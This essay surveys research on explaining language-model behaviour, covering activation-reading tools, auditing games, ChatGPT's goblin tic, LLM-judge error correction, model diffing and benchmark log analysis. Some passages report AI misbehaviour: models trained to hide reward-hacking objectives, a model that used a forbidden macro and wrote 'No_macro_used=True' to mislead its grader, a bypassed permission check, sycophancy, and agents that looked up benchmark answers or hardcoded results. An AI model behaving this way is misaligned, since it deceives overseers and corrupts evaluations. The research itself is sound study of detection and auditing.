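Several features of the test make it easier than explaining a strange transcript in practice. The team supplied the behaviour, its rate and the edit to consider, while someone with a strange transcript has to work out all three. The test leaves out edits with middling effects, between 15 and 50 points, which are presumably harder to predict. Every behaviour occurred in at least 30% of runs, so the test also excludes the rare events that people tend to post screenshots of. The team dropped claims with a vague mechanism, edits that changed more than one thing, and results that didn't reproduce. These filters, together with balancing true and false claims, cut the set from 4,433 claims to 1,294. Scores on the full set were a few points lower.

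Nobody knows how high a score is possible. Some edits may have effects that nobody could predict without running them. For example, the hero of a generated story may change from Sarah to Anna after a trivial rewording. The team tried to filter out such cases but can't be sure of having caught them all, so 73% could be close to the limit or far below it. Three reader models from three companies scored within 0.03 of one another, as we would expect if the transcript limited their scores, but they could also share blind spots. Newer models may score higher, and no people took the test.

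Gemma wrote its responses without a chain of thought. The team repeated the test on Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on, and a reader with only the transcript had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.81 without reasoning. The two tests used different claims, but the visible reasoning plausibly helped. Even with the reasoning, the reader gave a probability between 25% and 75% on about two-thirds of the claims.

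Some of the reasoning was misleading. In one case, Qwen had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 runs, citing the show's popularity in its reasoning. The show was first on the list. When the investigator moved it to the end, Qwen chose it in 4 of 30 runs.

In another case, a user asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was the world's first fascist dictator. Qwen wrote about the real, peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 runs, and in 27 of them the reasoning didn't discuss how to portray him. When Wilson's name was replaced with an invented one, the peace-seeking leader appeared in only 3 runs. A reader could have guessed that Qwen's knowledge of the real Wilson was overriding the request, but would have had to think of that explanation without help from the transcript.

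### Reading the activations as well

The team gave readers one of three tools meant to make a model's activations readable, and checked whether the readers' predictions improved.

The first is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the activations at one token into a short list of active features. Each feature responds to something more or less recognisable, such as text about AI regulation, and has a label that another model wrote in advance.

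The second is an activation oracle, a language model that takes another model's activations and a question in ordinary English as input. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on about a million examples. In some, the oracle had to work out what instructions a model had received, and in others, predict the words just before or after the point where the activations came from.

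The third, a natural-language autoencoder, consists of two models. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the first model for descriptions that allow an accurate rebuild. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) warn in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the descriptions often contain false details. One description of a couplet about a carrot quoted a line about a white jacket that was not in the text. They found that broad themes were more reliable than specific details, especially when the themes recurred across neighbouring tokens.

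Readers could use their tool up to five times per claim. These are the AUROC scores:

| Reader | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any reader, and two made Gemini clearly worse. The result was the same with more or fewer tool calls and with Qwen3-8B as the model under study. The team also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve each tool's prompts and settings, without success.

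The readers did use the tools' output. In one case, a user asked for the best small model for building a chatbot, and Gemma recommended MiniLM, which can't write text. From the transcript alone, the reader gave a 50% probability to the claim that Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that write text from models that don't, so the reader lowered the probability to 25%. The lower estimate was more accurate, since the added requirement made no difference.

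In another case, the autoencoder's descriptions misled the reader. A user of a tool for the streaming site Twitch asked about streamers' goals without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". That name appeared once in the prompt, as the default setting of a different tool. The reader noticed this and gave a 56% probability that changing the default would change Gemma's choice. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly mentioned famous streamers. The reader concluded that Gemma had thought of a celebrity, and lowered the probability to 32%. In fact Gemma had copied the default, and it stopped looking up xqc when the investigator changed that setting.

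The natural-language autoencoder made Opus 4.8 more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Opus 4.8's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on the false claims and fell from 73% to 63% on the true ones.

### Why the tools did not help

The tools' outputs nearly always mentioned both the behaviour and the feature of the prompt that the edit targeted, but they almost never said that the feature caused the behaviour. Another model checked the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions for 479 true claims and found such a statement for only 3 of them (0.6%). Looser hints appeared for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, but they mostly repeated what the reader could already see, and adding them to the reader's prediction changed the AUROC by 0.001.

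In terms of Pearl's ladder of causation, reading activations is observation, but the claims are about the effects of interventions. A description of the activations can show that Gemma was representing a random number between min and max, but the reader must still judge whether different names would have changed the answer. The team didn't let the readers alter the activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment.

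*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and then answer from that text. Such an oracle can look impressive on a test of what the activations contain, but it is of little use to someone who already has the transcript.

The team leaves open whether the causal link is missing from the activations or present but undetectable with current tools. If it is missing, researchers will need methods that trace how the model's components affect one another.

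### Auditing games, where the tools have worked

The failure was surprising because all three tools had done well in auditing games, in which researchers train a model to have a secret trait and auditors try to discover it.

For one game, Samuel Marks and others at Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on made-up documents about the biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They then taught it to exploit these supposed biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams discovered the hidden objective.

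Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave the same model to automated auditors. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors with that tool found the hidden motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing any training data. Without the tool, they succeeded in less than 3% of attempts, even with other interpretability tools.

Activation oracles have had similar successes. Karvonen and colleagues tested theirs on models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations.

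In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models that had received extra training on one narrow subject, such as false facts about baking cakes. They ran each model and its original version on random web text unrelated to the subject, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. An agent given these differences identified the broad subject for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that could only chat with the models but had ten times as many chats.

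This work also shows why the success may not carry over. When Minder and colleagues mixed an equal amount of unrelated text into the training data, their agents mostly could no longer identify the subject. Broad training of the kind that turns a raw model into a chatbot left little or no trace.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger benchmark to see how much the results depend on the training. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and not to confess to it. An auditing agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. On one group of models, tools that read or alter activations raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On a second group, trained on example conversations instead of documents describing the behaviour, the rate stayed at about 34%. On models with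 tougher training against confessing, the tools made the agent slightly worse. The best tool in the study had a helper model write many varied openings for the target to continue, without using activations, and raised the overall success rate from 35.5% to 58%.

The CHIVE team's explanation for the difference is that a planted trait looks out of place. If a model's activations are full of the word "gold" when nobody has mentioned gold, an auditor can see that something is odd without understanding causes. When an ordinary output is surprising, the cause is usually a detail of the prompt, and the auditor has to work out which of hundreds of visible details mattered.

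### Cases where nobody can run the edit

Anyone with access to Gemma could run the edits instead of the reading test. Companies mostly use activation-reading tools on questions they can't settle so easily, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. The team therefore calls its test a proxy. It also notes that most of the behaviours it studied are simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in short stories, and that more sophisticated behaviour may leave clearer signs in the activations.

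Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's activations on 16 evaluations. They found such signs in more than 5% of transcripts on ten of the evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested, so reading the transcripts could not have revealed the signs. Steering the activations towards awareness of being tested made the signs more common, and rewriting the prompts to be more realistic tended to make them rarer. These findings bear on a problem from the previous section, where researchers could discard only the runs in which Kimi K2.5 said it suspected a test.

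Evidence that the model was suspicious doesn't establish that the suspicion changed what it did. The CHIVE paper gives the example of a system card reporting that a model saw its bypass of a permission check as legitimate. This finding is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the check had it seen the bypass as illegitimate, and reading activations can't establish that. The paper concludes that causal claims based on such tools are only "suggestive evidence" for now.

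It adds that most case studies in system cards don't record what a reader would have concluded from the transcript alone. In one case that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros (shorthand commands that expand into longer code). It used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" in its script. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model was trying to mislead a grader. Most people who saw that line would have suspected the same, so it's hard to tell how much the autoencoder added.

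### Guessing a cause and choosing between causes

One defence of the tools is that they are meant for suggesting explanations, not for deciding between them. The CHIVE team tested this on four behaviours that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had explained with help from their autoencoder. In one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, which led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not.

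The team described each behaviour, but not its cause, to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, two older models trained before this work. They asked each model for its five best guesses at the cause, ten times per behaviour. For every model and behaviour, the cause found with the tool was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. For the Russian reply, Opus 4.1 guessed the faulty training data first in nine out of ten attempts.

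The test is small, and the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the answers, which may have made the causes easier to guess. Still, it suggests that a description of a strange output is usually enough to produce a short list containing roughly the right explanation. The team expects that a frontier model will rarely need more than 10 to 100 guesses. If so, the hard part is choosing the right explanation from the list, which is what the reading test measures.

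Sheshadri and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion from their audits. They found it easy to check a hypothesis against evidence but hard to come up with the right one. In one audit, the model's hidden behaviour was writing the expected test answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder identified features related to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the auditing agent asked generic coding questions and never considered this behaviour.

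The two findings are consistent because the investigators started with different information. In CHIVE, they knew the behaviour and needed its cause, whereas in an audit they don't know which of many possible behaviours they are looking for. Someone with a strange transcript also knows the behaviour, so they can expect to think of the right explanation fairly quickly but have trouble telling it from other candidates.

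### Training models to predict themselves

The team also used CHIVE's results to train two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, which is about fifty times as large. They showed each model one of its own transcripts, followed by a claim about an edit, and trained it to answer yes or no.

On new investigations, both trained models did about as well as Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts, with AUROCs within 0.03 of its score on every set. They also improved on hint experiments, which were not in their training. In one of these, a user asked whether somebody had behaved badly and added an opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always said it would have answered differently without the opinion. After training, it said so in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict and 9% of those where it hadn't. It separated the two kinds of case much less well on exam questions with planted hints,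 where the figures were 83% and 53%. The larger model still rarely reported any influence, and did so in only 11% of the cases where the user's opinion had changed its verdict.

Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. The team gave these explanations to other models and asked them to judge claims about edits. The explanations were specific, confident and often wrong, so they helped weak models judge the claims but made strong models worse at it.

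### Whether a model knows something about itself that others don't

A model that predicts its own behaviour may only have learned, from thousands of examples, how such a model tends to behave, or it may have privileged access, meaning information about its own workings that an outsider with the same evidence lacks. To test which is true, researchers train a second model on the same data about the first. If the first model has privileged access, it should predict itself better than the second model can.

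The CHIVE team ran this test in both directions with Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, using 23,944 examples for each. In both cases the outside model did as well as the model itself.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, had found the opposite with the same pair of models. They added a hint to multiple-choice questions and recorded whether Qwen's answer changed when they removed it, and to what. They trained Qwen and Llama to predict both results. Qwen got both right for 83.4% of questions and Llama for 58.1%. Qwen was also better than Llama at predicting the effect of replacing some of Qwen's activations with those from another prompt (64% to 54%).

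CHIVE doesn't settle why the results differ. The advantage may be fragile, since an earlier hint experiment with GPT-4o and a larger Llama model found none. Or it may take longer to appear on varied tasks. With hints, a model has little to learn about its general habits before it can start to use any inside information, but when there are thousands of unrelated behaviours, both models may still have been learning those habits when training ended.

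Other evidence is mixed too. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations were slightly more useful than another model's, even for Gemma models that write no hidden reasoning, so the advantage can't come only from a model's access to its reasoning text. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, cites a study in which models judged their own sampling temperature no better than they judged other models'.

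How much weight to give a model's account of itself depends partly on whether the model has privileged access to the causes of its behaviour. Without that access, it can only interpret its transcript as any other reader would, and on CHIVE's figures a good reader is wrong about a quarter of the time. A model with privileged access might report causes that no outsider could have found, but Li and colleagues still advise checking such reports against experiments when the stakes are high.

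## Counting across many outputs, and what counts miss

Some habits are too rare to notice in any one transcript. If a model calls a software bug a "little goblin" in one answer out of a thousand, a reader who sees that answer will probably take it for a joke, and rerunning the prompt will almost certainly not produce another goblin. People can detect the habit only by counting the word across a very large number of answers. OpenAI did this with ChatGPT's answers and then traced the habit back to training.

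### The goblins in ChatGPT

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the investigation began in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" and asked them to include both words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

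This ruled out that the researcher had remembered a few striking outputs and forgotten the rest. It didn't show that the model was responsible, since users might have been asking for more fantasy stories. The company wasn't very worried at that point.

A few months later, mentions jumped again with GPT-5.4, and staff looked at which users were getting them. ChatGPT let people choose a personality, and one of the options was called Nerdy. It accounted for 2.5% of all responses and 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". To compare it with everything else, divide each group's share of mentions by its share of responses:

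(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) = 26.7 / 0.34 ≈ 78

Responses from the Nerdy personality mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses. OpenAI took this as evidence that the goblins did not come from a general internet fashion, which would have spread more evenly. Two ordinary explanations remained. Nerdy's system prompt told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language", which might be enough to produce goblins. People who choose Nerdy may also talk about fantasy games more than other people.

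The staff suspected something else, because mentions had been growing from one model to the next. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a task, software scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several reward signals, one of which was meant to encourage the Nerdy style. With help from Codex, the staff compared responses to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the Nerdy signal tended to score the responses with those words higher.

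The responses answered the same task, so the signal can't have favoured the words just because they appear in tasks where everything scores well. Luck is also an unlikely explanation. It takes at least 21 datasets to get 76.2% (16 out of 21), and a signal equally likely to favour or disfavour the words would favour them in 16 or more of 21 independent datasets only about 1% of the time.

The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the words from the effect of the surrounding style. A response with a goblin in it is probably more playful throughout, and the signal was meant to reward playfulness. Anyone with access to the signal could check by changing "goblin" to "problem" in the same responses and rescoring them. OpenAI doesn't report doing this.

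The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the model also mentioned goblins without it. So OpenAI staff tracked the mentions during training, with and without the prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. The prompt alone therefore couldn't explain the rise. OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably spread from the Nerdy training to the rest of the model's behaviour. However, another part of training that raised both rates would produce the same pattern.

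The company also described how such a habit could reinforce itself. Developers reuse some of a model's responses as examples for later training, so a tic that earned a high reward can end up among the responses a model is trained to imitate. A search of the examples used to train GPT-5.5 found many containing "goblin" and "gremlin", as well as other tics, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

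Some of the best evidence comes from GPT-5.5, which mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. It never had the Nerdy personality, so neither the Nerdy prompt nor the people who chose it can explain the increase. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex not to mention goblins or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

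### What the goblin counts leave open

The text of the post gives only relative figures. A 175% rise could take goblins from 1 answer in 100,000 to 2.75 in 100,000, or from 1 in 100 to 2.75 in 100, and these call for very different levels of concern. The factor of 78 has the same limitation. *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, by the blogger andreea, lists other omissions, including confidence intervals and any estimate of how much the prompt, the reward and the recycled examples each contributed to the rise.

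The direct test of the reward would be to train a copy of the model without it, changing nothing else, and count again. OpenAI reports no such run. For later models, it removed the reward signal and also filtered creature words out of the training data, so if the goblin mentions disappear, that alone won't show which change was responsible.

Two results are also hard to reconcile. Mentions rose about equally with and without the Nerdy prompt in training, but not in real conversations. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from*, a news article with the same title as the company's post, reports that between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 mentions rose by 3,881% (about 40-fold) under Nerdy, 737% under Quirky and 265% under Friendly, and fell under Efficient and Professional. The two results may be compatible, because real users' requests differ from the training tasks and an instruction to be efficient may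 suppress jokes of every kind. But they suggest that the habit spread mostly to the personalities that were already playful.

Readers of the post also asked why the model had started on goblins. One suggested that it had picked up the word from a popular blog post that called GPT-5 a "research goblin", but dropped the idea after learning that people had apparently noticed goblins months before that post appeared. Reinforcement learning can only make a response more likely if the model already writes it sometimes, so the reward explains why goblins became more common but not where the first ones came from. andreea thinks the model had probably absorbed them from programmers, who blame things on a "cache gremlin" or a "parser gremlin". The model may have settled on goblins rather than imps or pixies by chance. If the reward favoured all small, comic creatures equally, whichever one the model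 happened to write most often early on would have been rewarded most.

I would trust the main finding, that the Nerdy reward amplified the habit, because several checks support it and they could have failed in different ways. How much of the rise the reward caused is much less certain.

andreea's best point concerns what the staff didn't count. The investigation began with complaints that the model was overfamiliar, and the post never returns to them. Goblins are funny and easy to search for. A growing fondness for compliments, or for a certain way of building an argument, would be neither, and the same kind of training could produce it.

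### Counting behaviours that aren't words

To count a behaviour such as overfamiliarity, researchers usually give another language model, called a judge, a written definition and have it label every output. The judge's mistakes distort the count in predictable ways.

Suppose the shop's developer wants to know how often the assistant is rude, and has a judge read 10,000 conversations. The assistant is really rude in 1% of them, or 100. The judge detects 90% of rude conversations and wrongly flags 2% of polite ones. It therefore flags 90 of the rude conversations and 198 of the 9,900 polite ones, for a total of 288. The measured rate is 2.9%, nearly three times the true one, and more than two-thirds of the flagged conversations are false alarms. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the general relationship, which in plain words is

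measured rate = detection rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

With the same judge, other true rates come out like this:

| True rate | Measured rate | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 31% |
| 2% | 3.8% | 48% |
| 10% | 10.8% | 83% |
| 50% | 46.0% | 98% |

The distortion is worst for rare behaviours, which are often the ones people worry about most. It also makes changes look smaller. If the assistant's true rate of rudeness doubled from 1% to 2%, the measured rate would rise by less than a third.

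Solving the equation for the true rate gives a correction, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

For the shop, this is (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or 1%. The developer has to estimate the judge's two error rates from conversations that people have labelled, and small mistakes in those estimates can change the result a lot. If people label 200 polite conversations and the judge wrongly flags 4 of them, the estimated false-alarm rate is 2%, but the Wilson interval runs from about 0.8% to 5%. A false-alarm rate of 0.8% would give a corrected rudeness rate of 2.3%, while anything above 2.9% would give a negative one. The correction removes the bias but leaves the developer unsure whether the assistant is ever rude.

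*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is not much better than chance. If a judge flags 55% of real cases and 45% of the others, the correction divides by only 0.1, so a one-point error in the measured rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate. Reusing the error rates for a second model also assumes that the judge makes the same mistakes on both. If a newer assistant jokes more, and the judge mistakes 3% of its polite conversations for rude ones instead of 2%, the corrected rate of rudeness will be about 2.1% for the newer model and 1% for the old one, even though both are rude equally often.

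A rare behaviour does at least produce few enough flags to read. The developer could read all 288 flagged conversations and find the 90 real cases. They would then need only the detection rate to estimate the total (90 / 0.9 = 100). In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about searching for events such as a coding agent deleting a database. People can easily weed out the false alarms, so the judge's definition should be broad enough to miss very little.

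Judges can also miss most of what they are looking for. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that checked agents handling customers' transactions and recognised only about 20% of defect patterns. In one test it flagged nothing, and the correction doesn't help there, because zero divided by any detection rate is still zero. The paper concludes that a near-zero rate from such a judge is uninformative. That conclusion would be too strong if the judge missed cases at random. If it detected one real case in five, no flags in 1,000 conversations would put the true rate below about 1.5%, by the rule of three. But a judge that can't recognise some kinds of defect will miss them however many conversations it reads.

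### Looking for differences nobody has listed

Researchers have to know what to count before they can count it, and they knew to count goblins only because one researcher had noticed them. Newer methods use language models to compare the outputs of two models and suggest how they differ.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. For each prompt, a language model listed how the two responses differed. Software then grouped similar remarks, and another model summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "model B uses more tables". A judge tested each hypothesis on responses to 500 new prompts, recording how often the described behaviour appeared and how often it identified the right model. The team also tried a version that used a sparse autoencoder, described in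 the previous section, to find the features that differed most between the two models' responses.

Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and both methods found changes that Google had not documented. The newer version used more tables and mathematical notation. The researchers checked this with a plain text search, which found tables in 13.9% of responses, up from 0.7%, and formulas in 11.1%, up from 5.2%.

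Both methods also missed an important effect of training, which had made one of the team's test models assume, without saying so, that the user was a woman. Few of the 1,000 prompts gave the model a chance to reveal this assumption, and it seldom did even on those. The methods instead reported real side effects of the training, such as shorter answers and more factual errors.

Searching for hundreds of differences at once will turn up false ones by chance (see the section on random sampling). Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) designed the method in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* to limit these false findings. They sort prompts into groups by topic. For each group, a language model looks at about 20 pairs of responses and writes one hypothesis about how the two models being compared differ. A second language model uses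 the hypothesis to score new responses without knowing which model wrote them. A statistical test then checks whether the scores separate the two models, with a threshold set so that only about 5% of the hypotheses that pass should be false.

They first tested the method on a model that they had secretly instructed to take on a particular character, using 36 characters and four runs of each. In every run, at least one hypothesis identified the character, even though the prompts it came from concerned other traits. They then tried three kinds of modification that people make to real models:

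| Modification | Hypotheses that passed, on 135 sets of personality questions | Hypotheses that passed, on 50 groups of sentences to complete |
|---|---|---|
| Training on a stronger model's reasoning | 108 | 25 |
| Editing ten facts directly in the parameters | 41 | 37 |
| Training a model to forget Harry Potter | 0 | 10 |

The zero is as important as the larger numbers. If the team had used the usual 5% threshold on 135 hypotheses, about seven would have passed by chance.

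The ten edited facts had the strangest effects. On a standard test based on the model's yes-or-no answers to personality questions, the edited model looked almost unchanged. In longer text, it strayed into the politics of Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union and described entertainers as political figures. One of the edits concerned Tirana, the capital of Albania. Pope and colleagues suggest that this edit affected what the model wrote on unrelated subjects, which is plausible, but they didn't test it by leaving that edit out.

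They note that a successful hypothesis helps a judge tell the two models apart, but some of its clauses may still be wrong, and it doesn't explain why the models differ. They also warn that the method looks at typical responses and may miss rare failures, so I doubt it would have caught the goblins early. A word that appears in one answer per thousand will turn up about once in a comparison of a thousand prompts.

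### An update that passed its tests

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's checks before releasing the model. The model did well on the standard tests, including most of those about behaviour, and a small group of trial users seemed to like it. Some of the staff who specialise in model behaviour talked to it and reported that it "felt" slightly off. None of them named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone. None of the company's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. The company released the model on the strength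 of the good results, despite the unease of a few staff.

The trial could hardly have revealed the problem, because OpenAI judges trials partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and one change in the update was a new reward signal made from the same ratings. People often approve of answers that agree with them, so the better a model has learned to flatter, the better it will do on those ratings. Running the trial on ten times as many users would have made the result more precise but just as misleading.

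The company thinks that the new signal and several other changes, each of which had looked like an improvement by itself, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and reports no experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

OpenAI concluded that it should give hands-on testing more weight and be willing to block a release because of it. I think that's right, but the testers' unease is famous because it preceded a failure. The company doesn't report how often testers felt the same about updates that turned out to be fine, so nobody outside can say how reliable a warning it was. It was still reason enough to read more of the model's conversations and look for what was bothering the testers. A judge using a written definition of sycophancy could then have measured how often it occurred.

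### Reading the logs behind a score

A benchmark score is also a count. It gives the number of tasks in a standard test set that an agent passed, but not how it passed them. Kirgis and colleagues read the transcripts of 13 agents on τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent plays an airline's customer-service assistant and another model plays the customer. The agent must look things up in a database and follow a written policy.

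They began with the tasks that almost every agent failed, and with those where the more capable agents did relatively worse. Stronger agents doing worse can point to a wrong answer key, because an agent that applies the policy correctly will then fail. Language-model judges read the full record of each attempt, without being told whether it had passed, and decided whether it should have. The team then checked every suspect task by hand and found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine the answer key contradicted the policy, in eight the instructions to the simulated customer were ambiguous, and in eight the database or the grading had errors.

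The usual measure on this benchmark is the chance that an agent succeeds at a task five times out of five. Across the 13 agents, it averaged 20.8% on all the tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones, which implies that agents passed the faulty tasks five times in a row less than 2% of the time. Removing tasks because agents fail them would raise any score, so the result depends on the faults being real. The manual checks are one reason to think they are, and Kirgis and colleagues later learned that another team had already found many of the same problems.

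Logs can also show that a score is too high. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for 21,730 runs, and used language models to search many of the logs. On a web research test, they found eight cases in which an agent had looked up the answer in the benchmark's data on Hugging Face or in a published paper. On two scientific programming tests, some agents wrote plausible-looking results straight into their code to get past the checks. The team also found that one set of agent software supplied with the airline benchmark included real test tasks among its worked examples. They had already paid for the runs with that software and had to throw out the results.

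Such effects can be large. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) compares five scores that agents got through a flaw in the test with scores for the same work without the flaw. On a scale from 0 to 1, the flaws added between 0.447 and 1.00. In the most extreme case, an empty submission got full marks. The researchers picked these cases because they had already confirmed a flaw in each, so the figures show how large the effect can be, not how common it is.

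Scores also leave out harm. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents had booked flights with the wrong credit card, which most benchmarks count the same as giving no answer. On the valid airline tasks, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores, but simulated customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's policy about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Language models do most of this reading, so the points about judge errors apply here too. Kapoor and colleagues checked a sample of the flagged logs by hand, which measures false alarms but not what the judge missed. Kirgis and colleagues accept the problem but argue that spotting a particular behaviour in a finished log is much easier than doing the task, so a model that is a poor agent can still be a decent reader.

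People can also mistake patterns across logs for causal effects. In Kapoor and colleagues' runs, agents that took steps to check their results were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed. Checking may well help, but an agent that is stuck has nothing to check, so successful runs would contain more checking even if it made no difference. Kirgis and colleagues advise against drawing causal conclusions from such figures without an experiment. A simple one here could be to run the same tasks with and without an instruction to check the answer.
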